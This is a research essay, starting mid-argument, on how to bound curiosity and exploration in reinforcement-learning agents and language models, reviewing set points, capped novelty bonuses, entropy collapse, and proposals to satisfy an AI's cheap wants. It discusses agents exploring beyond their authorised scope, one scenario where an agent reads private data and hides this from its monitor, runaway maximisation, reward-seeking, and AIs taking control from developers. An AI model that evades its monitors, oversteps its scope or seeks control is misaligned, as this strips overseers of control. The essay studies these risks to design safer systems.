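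This is a firmer rule than a weighted sum, but an agent that learns from noisy results can't apply it exactly. If two arms give the same amount of food on average, no finite number of pulls can prove that they tie, so the agent can never be sure that it should use curiosity to choose between them. Hüyük and Tekin show that prior knowledge solves this. If the agent knows the best arm's average reward, or a close enough figure, its total regret stays finite however long it runs. One of their algorithms also keeps regret finite when the agent only has to reach a good-enough threshold. This approach suits satiable needs well because the designer already knows the set point.

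Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, used a softer ordering. Their agent maximises

$$-\sum_k e^{-(V_k - c_k)}$$

where $V_k$ is the expected total reward for objective $k$ and $c_k$ sets its priority. They used $c = 5$ for needs and $c = 0$ for curiosity. The value of one more small unit of an objective is $e^{-(V_k - c_k)}$, so it depends on how much the agent already has:

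| Need | Curiosity | Value of a little more need | Value of a little more curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 148 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An agent with an unmet need cares almost only about that need. Once the need reaches 5, curiosity counts as much as the need, and the agent then tries to keep the two in balance.

Al-Husaini and Rolf compared this agent with one that maximised a weighted sum, in two grid worlds with useful and dangerous squares. They ran each agent ten times for 100,000 steps and measured how often the running total for a need was well below zero.

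| World and need | Weighted sum | Priority method |
|---|---|---|
| Small, one combined need | 43.8% of the time | 1.1% |
| Small, energy | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| Small, health | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Large, one combined need | 91.4% | 2.2% |
| Large, energy | 96.8% | 9.9% |
| Large, health | 57.5% | 2.2% |

The priority agent found the valuable squares about as reliably as the other agent in the large world, and faster in the small one. The difference in neglected needs is large, but a sum with a smaller weight on curiosity might have narrowed it. Both agents also needed a cap on the curiosity reward at each step to explore successfully, so the ordering wasn't the only limit on curiosity.

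In a strict ordering of objectives, only curiosity still guides the agent once every need is met, and curiosity has no upper limit. Al-Husaini and Rolf want an agent to explore at that point because it may find better resources. In their grids, the agent can harm only itself. In a town, the same agent would consider the plans that keep its store full and choose the one that takes it into the most new rooms. It needs another objective, ranked above curiosity, that protects other people's houses.

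A strict ordering can also fail by suppressing curiosity entirely. If one more lock always makes the agent's store slightly safer, adding a lock always beats exploring on the first objective, so curiosity never affects the choice. A designer can fix this by counting the need as met at, for example, a 99% chance of a full store. The agent may then accept up to a 1% risk of the store not being full to satisfy its curiosity, even if it only explores a single room.

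### Many objectives with diminishing returns

The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas proposes giving agents many objectives and making the utility of each concave, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. Some objectives have a set point, as hunger does, while the utility of others just flattens out. If the utility of each of two objectives is its square root, 8 units of one and none of the other are worth 2.8, while 4 units of each are worth 4 in total, so the agent does better by pursuing what it has least of than by accumulating one thing. Al-Husaini and Rolf's formula is concave in the same way.

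How well this restrains curiosity depends on whether the curve has a ceiling. Suppose the agent counts breaking into houses as a loss of 10, and its curiosity about $C$ new rooms is worth one of the following:

| Worth of $C$ new rooms | Rooms needed to outweigh the loss |
|---|---|
| $C$ | more than 10 |
| $\sqrt{C}$ | more than 100 |
| $\ln(1 + C)$ | about 22,000 |
| $1 - e^{-C/10}$ | no number is enough |

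Diminishing returns alone only raise the number of rooms, and a capable agent may be able to reach 22,000. A ceiling makes the protection permanent, provided the harm counts for more than the ceiling. (The cap that some developers put on novelty bonuses for language models limits curiosity in a similar way.)

If a curiosity reward approaches an upper limit without reaching it, each new room the agent explores still adds a little. An agent with no other objective will therefore keep looking for new rooms even when they add almost nothing. Adding more objectives helps only if they cover whatever the search might damage.

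### Curiosity with a set point

A set point would remove that last incentive, because beyond it more novelty does harm. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation*, seem from their title to offer this. Their reward is the difference between two prediction errors:

$$r = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_f \rVert - \alpha \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_k \rVert$$

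The first prediction, $\hat{s}_f$, uses the current state and action. The second, $\hat{s}_k$, also uses the agent's next action. The reward is high when the first prediction is poor and the second is good, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the situation is hard to learn but familiar. If the errors are 5 and 1 and $\alpha$ is 1, the reward is 4. On a screen of static, both errors would be about the same, so the reward would be close to zero.

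One experiment tested the reward in a world of three connected rooms. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 7, the agent spent more time near the doorways, where movement is hardest to predict, and its model of the world improved. Purely random movement produced a slightly better model than the curious agent's, with an error of 0.67 against 0.87, but only because every episode started in a random place. When every episode began in the bottom room, random agents reached the top room far less often than curious ones.

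The "homeostatic" term makes the agent prefer familiar situations. It doesn't set an amount of novelty at which the agent has had enough.

A set point for curiosity could work like Berlyne's preferred level of stimulation. Suppose the agent tracks its level of recent novelty, with a set point of 5. Each new room adds 1, and a tenth of the level fades every hour. The agent needs about one new room every two hours to stay near 5. Breaking into a thousand houses at once would push the level to about 1,000, much further from the set point than if the agent had stayed at home.

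A satiable drive limits how fast an agent explores but not how much it explores over its lifetime. At 12 rooms a day, it would still explore 4,380 rooms a year. If the designer rewards reductions in the drive, though, an agent at its set point can't expect any further net reward. It explores only to avoid boredom, and being switched off would also end the boredom. The main risk is that the agent satisfies the drive with something useless, such as static, so the designer still has to choose a measure of novelty that ignores noise.

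### Leaving exploration to a human mentor

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter go further in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) by proposing an agent that does not do its own exploring. The agent runs in a sealed room with a human operator and seeks only to maximize its reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing the agent could arrange outside would increase that reward.

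For some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions while the agent watches. The agent estimates how much it would learn from watching, $g$, and hands over control with probability $\eta g$, capped at 1. Each episode therefore adds at least $\eta g^2$ to what the agent expects to learn. By the same argument as for the eight rooms, the total can't exceed the agent's starting uncertainty, so handovers must become rarer. If the agent starts with 3 bits of uncertainty and $\eta$ is 1, it can expect at most 12 episodes in which the chance of a handover is a half or more, and at most 300 in which it is a tenth or more.

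Information gain determines when the mentor acts, but the agent gets no reward for gaining information, so it has no reason to choose plans that would teach it more. The agent also doesn't need to try everything, because it is only guaranteed to eventually do at least as well as the mentor, not as well as possible.

The design's safety depends on the mentor and the sealed room. The agent won't learn about options the mentor never tries. The method also takes human time, mostly early on, and doesn't suit an agent that has to work in the open world. The mathematics assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, so the agent may not defer to the mentor again when something happens that none of them cover.

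### Whether restraint would last

Several of these designs depend on an agent that wants only a certain amount and then stops. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a very capable AI would stay that way. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of their book's online supplement, they imagine a lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind. Even someone who doesn't mind work might find handing the job over just as easy as doing it. They write, "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." An agent that wants ten new rooms a week might build a scout that maps the whole country, or change itself into one.

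*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the same supplement, gives the reason behind the analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares think a planner that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than one that pushes only a little, not too precisely, and without building anything that pushes harder. They predict that penalising an AI in training for trying too hard would produce a superficial fix that would fail by the time the AI was capable enough to cure cancer. They also expect that companies won't try to make their AIs lazy, since tireless agents are more profitable.

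The argument about the scout is strongest for an agent that is indifferent to excess. An agent with a set point has a reason not to build a scout that brings back a thousand rooms, because overshooting would leave the agent worse off by its own present standard. SatisfIA's aspirations have the same advantage because they also count overshooting as a miss. But the agent might still build a tireless servant to hit the target exactly, so the set point needs a tolerance around it.

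An agent that finds it equally easy to do the job or to build a servant has no reason to prefer the servant. A small penalty for side effects would tip the choice towards doing the job itself, much as a small curiosity bonus tipped it towards building the servant. Thorstad's distinction applies here too, since it is easier to show that an agent could delegate to a maximiser than that it would.

These replies assume that the agent has the objective its designers wrote down. The claim about simple structures is mainly about what training finds, so a better formula doesn't answer it. Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim with what they call a recurring lesson of past research, but they don't measure how often training produces one structure or the other. Redwood Research thinks ordinary training could produce an AI that is easy to satisfy. Its proposal could be useful even if the restraint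 lasted only while developers depended on that particular system.

Developers could test part of the disagreement directly by offering a satiable agent an easy way to call on a more driven one and checking whether it does so more often as training continues. An increase would be good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, but if the agent refused, they could still reply that the prediction concerns much more capable agents.

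## Exploration and satiation in language models

Most of the agents discussed so far moved through grid worlds, pulled slot-machine arms or played Atari games. Language models start with far more knowledge, but developers who train them by reinforcement learning still have to get them to explore. A model solving a maths problem explores by trying lines of reasoning it would not usually choose.

### Why a model's answers narrow

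Maths and programming suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the result. In a common method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each gets a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage $A$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

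Success with an approach therefore leads to more success with the same approach. If a model tries algebra more often than geometry, it also has more successes with algebra, which makes it try algebra even more. Its choices become more predictable, so their entropy falls. When entropy falls steeply early in training, researchers call it "entropy collapse", and it can leave a model stuck with a mediocre approach.

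*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured the collapse in entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, during training on about 17,000 maths problems. Entropy soon fell to a low level. The model's score on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose sharply and then levelled off. The model also became overconfident. It gave higher probabilities to both its right and wrong answers and distinguished less between them.

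The researchers then trained the model with a bonus that kept entropy near its starting level. The bonus has a weight of zero unless entropy $\mathcal{H}$ falls below a threshold $\delta$:

$$\alpha = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } \mathcal{H} < \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The number $c$ grows a little after each training step with too little entropy and shrinks after each step with enough. Entropy fell at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold. The AIME score kept rising and passed that of the model without the bonus, so the model could improve without losing variety.

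An ordinary entropy bonus always rewards higher entropy, but this one stops whenever the model's answers are varied enough. Above that threshold, the bonus doesn't push entropy down, but it gives the model no reason to raise it further.

More entropy isn't always better. When Jin and colleagues trained on maths alone, entropy correlated strongly and negatively with scores on a programming test (−0.89), but positively with scores on a test of following instructions (0.63). The correlation was weak on most of the other tests.

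Developers can also prevent the collapse without a bonus by loosening GRPO's limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. The limit is usually 1.2 times the old value, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. Raising the limit to 1.28 times prevented the collapse by helping rare tokens in successful answers. Training on less varied problems made the collapse worse, although a model trained on about 600 problems scored about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

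### A capped bonus for surprising answers

In *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted to reward unfamiliar reasoning directly. They first tried counting visits by compressing each answer into a short code and tallying how often each code appeared. Most answers got the same or similar codes, so the counts could not distinguish them.

They turned instead to the model's own probabilities. The bonus for an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$ is its average surprise:

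$$B = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gave each token, given the question and the tokens before it. A model could earn this bonus by writing improbable nonsense, so the researchers capped it at a fraction of the task reward:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega \min\left( \frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B \right)$$

They set $\kappa$ to 3 and $\alpha$ to 1, so the cap is a third of the task reward. The weight $\omega$ changes during training. With a weight of 1, and assuming for simplicity that every token in an answer had the same probability, the rewards are:

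| Probability of each token | Surprise | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.05 | −0.95 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.22 | −0.78 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.33 | −0.67 |

With the bonus, a wrong answer can never get more reward than a correct one, however surprising it is. Correct answers get more reward if they are unfamiliar, and the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the model's confidence in it. The bonus also helped with overconfidence. Under ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones, but with the bonus it stayed more confident in the correct ones.

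The gains were modest. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, another small open model, its average score on four sets of maths problems rose from 48.2 to 50.6. On AIME 2024, its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 tries rose from 41.9% to 48.5%.

These gains depended on removing the bonus during training:

| How the bonus weight changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
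| Constant | 48.2 |
| Steady decline | 48.7 |
| Decline along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| High at first, then an abrupt drop | 50.6 |

With a constant weight, entropy kept fluctuating. Dai and colleagues think gentler declines in the weight performed worse because they weakened exploration too early.

The cap makes the bonus satiable within a single answer. Once the typical token has a probability of about 72% or less, further surprise adds no reward. But each new answer can earn another third of a point, so a model that stays unsure of its own words can earn 333 points over a thousand answers. The cap limits the reward for each answer but never completes the objective, so the bonus remains available until the developers' schedule ends it.

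The cap also doesn't always keep the bonus's effect on training small. Suppose the model has mastered a problem and all eight of its answers are correct. Without a bonus they all earn 1, so every advantage is zero and training changes nothing. Now suppose the bonus raises four of the rewards to 1.3 and the other four to 1.1. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1 and −1. The model would get the same advantages if half its answers were right and half wrong, but here the training signal comes entirely from the bonus.

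The agent with the full store had the same problem, since it used curiosity to choose between plans that were equally good for food. A smaller weight hardly helps, because the division scales the differences back up. This may be another reason abrupt removal worked better than gradual removal, though the experiment didn't test this.

Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus that shrinks by itself, without a fading schedule. In another training method, PPO, a component called the critic predicts how well an unfinished answer will turn out. They gave the critic several separate outputs, trained each on a different sample of the data, and rewarded the model where the predictions disagreed. The disagreement fell steadily as the same kinds of reasoning came up again. With 16 outputs, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6. The predictions disagreed more on sets of problems outside the critic's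 training data, so a constant supply of new problems could sustain the bonus.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Whether capable models explore well when people use them is a separate question. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on AI research, where each experiment uses expensive computing time. It used eight open-ended problems, on topics such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Another AI agent, the same one for every model, wrote and ran the code, so that differences in programming skill would matter less. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

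Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt was the standard. If that expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a human attempt cost $9,123.

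Exploration here is a means to a goal, so a model that can already predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what would make it abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by about 40%, but the uncertainty range included no improvement.

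The models still had weaknesses. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. When the scoring method was hidden on four problems, the efficiency of the two models tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. When 540 of the models' final solutions were classified, none had a component that was new to the literature, but neither did the human solutions.

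The goal in every TasteVal problem is to get the highest possible score, and the designers made sure that the best achievable score was far out of reach. Opus 5.5 therefore explored efficiently while pursuing an insatiable objective, and TasteVal doesn't test whether a model stops once it has done enough. To test satiation, researchers could ask for a particular score and measure how much of the remaining budget the model uses after reaching it.

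The results also don't show how Opus 5.5 learned to explore. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that research skill may be improving as a by-product of general ability, and that leading developers may not yet train for it directly. Dai and colleagues published their bonus formula and settings, but for a 4-billion-parameter open model. Neither study shows whether Anthropic or OpenAI uses a curiosity bonus to train its strongest models. Pretraining and ordinary task reward could be enough without one, since agents can learn to explore as a means to other goals.

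### Keeping a balance

A model that explores well may still be bad at holding a bounded target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested the common assumption that language models are safer than other reinforcement learning agents in this respect because they predict the next token instead of persistently pursuing a goal. Pihlakas had earlier argued for giving agents concave utilities.

The *BioBlue* tests put language models in simple environments that run for many steps. In some, the model has to keep one or more variables near a set point, and in others it has to balance several objectives that have no upper limit. Suppose a food level starts at its set point of 10 and falls by 1 at each step. A model that adds 1 unit per step keeps the level on target. If the model adds 3 units per step instead, the level reaches 30 after ten steps, twice as far from the target as if the model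 had added nothing.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that language models drifted from keeping a balance to maximising. They call it strange that runaway optimisation appears in language models too. The drift suggests that stating a satiable objective clearly isn't enough to make a model follow it.

The drift doesn't show that the models wanted more, because a model in a long, repetitive task could also lose track of the target and continue the pattern of its recent actions. Repeating the target at every step would help separate the two explanations, since a reminder should correct forgetting but not a preference for more. The tests also date from 2025, before Opus 5.5, so researchers would have to repeat them to find out whether current models drift as much.

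### Curiosity beyond the task

A model can also explore or seek information beyond its assigned task or authorised scope. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the drive to do this curiosity, and treats it as one of five motives that could lead a model away from what people intend. The researchers tried to measure it in 13 models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ten open models (five versions of Qwen, two of DeepSeek, and one each of GLM, Kimi and MiniMax).

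The curiosity score is the average of two tests. The first measures how often the model asks for clarification when given 200 ambiguous requests. The second measures how often it chooses to explore something unknown in 150 multiple-choice questions where exploring reduces safety.

Curiosity generally scored low compared with the other motives. Many models scored around 0.5 or more for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and for favouring AI over humans. In Qwen3.5-27B, which the researchers studied most closely, curiosity was not among the motives that scored above 0.3.

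But averaging the two tests doesn't distinguish asking for clarification from taking risks to explore. A model that asks for clarification 60% of the time and never takes a risk to explore scores 0.3, and so does a model that never asks and takes the risky option 60% of the time. Asking what an ambiguous request means is usually worthwhile for the information it provides, and a designer would want more of it. Only the risky exploration resembles the behavior of the agent that breaks into houses to see new rooms.

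The researchers also built 20 simulated scenarios, five of which involve curiosity. In one, an agent that may read only approved web pages finds a link to private data. It fails if it reads the data and hides this from its monitor, which is a reasonable test of exploring beyond the task. In a less convincing scenario, the user asks the agent to delete a malware sample, while the system's instructions tell it to keep a hidden copy. An agent that keeps the copy may be following those instructions rather than acting out of curiosity.

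Huang and colleagues multiply their scores for motives, dangerous capabilities and evading monitors to get an overall score, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. This score correlated at 0.84 with how often each model failed in the scenarios. Because the score combines 13 measures, the correlation supports the set as a whole but is weak evidence about curiosity alone.

### Whether the habit outlasts the bonus

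Developers can remove a curiosity bonus before they release a model, but the model may keep what the bonus taught it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how traits spread during training, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average of a trait $z$ as

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

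In biology, $w$ is the number of offspring, and reward plays a similar part in training. The paper's first experiment trained a simple policy on a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that happened to correlate with quality became more common, although the reward didn't measure it, and a trait that correlated with poor quality became rarer. A trait that no action showed at the start couldn't spread.

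Exploration can spread in the same way. Suppose half of a model's answers are exploratory, and training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward. If the average reward is 0.6 for exploratory answers and 0.4 for the others, the exploratory share rises from 50% to 60% in one round, without any bonus for exploration.

Now suppose both kinds earn 0.5, but the exploratory ones also get a bonus of 0.1. After ten rounds they make up about 86% of the answers. If the developers then remove the bonus, both kinds earn 0.5 again, so the covariance is zero and the share stays at 86%. The share falls only if exploratory answers begin to earn less than the others. If they earned 0.4, the share would fall to about 40% after another ten rounds.

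A lasting habit of exploring is a particular concern for satiable objectives. Once the store is full, exploring often makes no difference to the task reward, so further training does not discourage the habit. The HyperX agents stopped exploring when their bonus faded, but in their environment a first visit to an object lost reward on average.

A habit of varied reasoning on maths problems is much narrower than a general desire for novelty. Which of these develops may depend on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training produces reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward and does it. More varied training made reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety could make it dominant even when it was very rare at the start. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues made a similar prediction in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a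 mathematical framework for how traits spread. They expect that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments.

Suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts, spread evenly over different kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind has 10,000 attempts in which to develop if there are 10 kinds, but only 100 if there are 1,000. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards can benefit from all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

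If a model learned that nobody was rewarding novelty, it would keep exploring if it had a lasting taste for novelty but stop if it was only seeking reward. Developers could tell the two apart by adapting the test Højmark and colleagues ran on o3, using invented documents about a grader that either rewards novelty or ignores it. These theories are mostly about toy models so far, and neither settles what happens to a curiosity bonus in a large language model.

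### Satisfying cheap preferences

If training leaves a model with unintended wants, developers could try to satisfy them. Redwood Research proposes giving an AI nearly everything it wants that takes few resources to provide, as long as developers don't catch it undermining their control. One such want is likely to be a wish for high scores. Developers could award the full score after every task, and even use that score to update a copy of the model that they never deploy.

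The proposal extends its comparison with hunger to dogs. A hungry dog may work harder for a trainer who controls the food. But if the trainer can't see the dog, or someone has spilled food nearby, hunger makes the dog less useful. Redwood Research thinks AI safety research resembles the case with spilled food, because people can't easily check the work, and an AI that wants a high score may be able to get one without doing the work well.

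To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice:

- a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for doing the task well;
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise some neutral outcome.

The developers would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent, then pay that amount whenever it appeared to cooperate. If all the AI's unintended wants are cheap to satisfy, it should try to take control only when its chance of success is higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will pay. An AI that is 95% confident would need a chance of about 94%, while one that is 50% confident would need just under 50%, so a broken promise could undo much of the benefit.

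Some wants are harder to satisfy than they sound. An AI that wants a high score on each task is easy to satisfy, but not if it wants the scores because they give it influence over future models. The procedure also works best if the AI's wants on one task don't depend on what it gets on others. A wish to see one new puzzle per task would meet that condition, unlike an open-ended wish to keep learning.

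Redwood Research thinks the biggest obstacle at present is probably finding out what an AI wants. An AI may not believe the offer, or may hide wants it expects developers to disapprove of. In two informal trials, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a guaranteed donation to charity in one trial and rejected both options in the other.

The proposal includes objections besides the worry that satisfying an AI's easy wants leaves its ambitious ones to drive its behavior. Satisfied AIs would give developers fewer examples of misbehavior to study. Redwood Research also doesn't expect the method to keep working once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity, which concedes part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that restraint won't last.

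People who commented on drafts disagreed most about whether a satisfied AI would still be useful. Some couldn't see why it would become less useful, while others were nearly certain it would. An AI may keep looking for a solution after its code has failed for the tenth time because it wants reward. Without that desire, it might settle for poor work, much as an agent with a full store of food stops looking for more.

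Redwood Research suggests measuring this effect before deployment and correcting it with a little training. But training an AI to try harder could make it harder to satisfy, so a payment that used to be enough might no longer be. Redwood Research acknowledges that there may be a fundamental trade-off between safety and trying hard.
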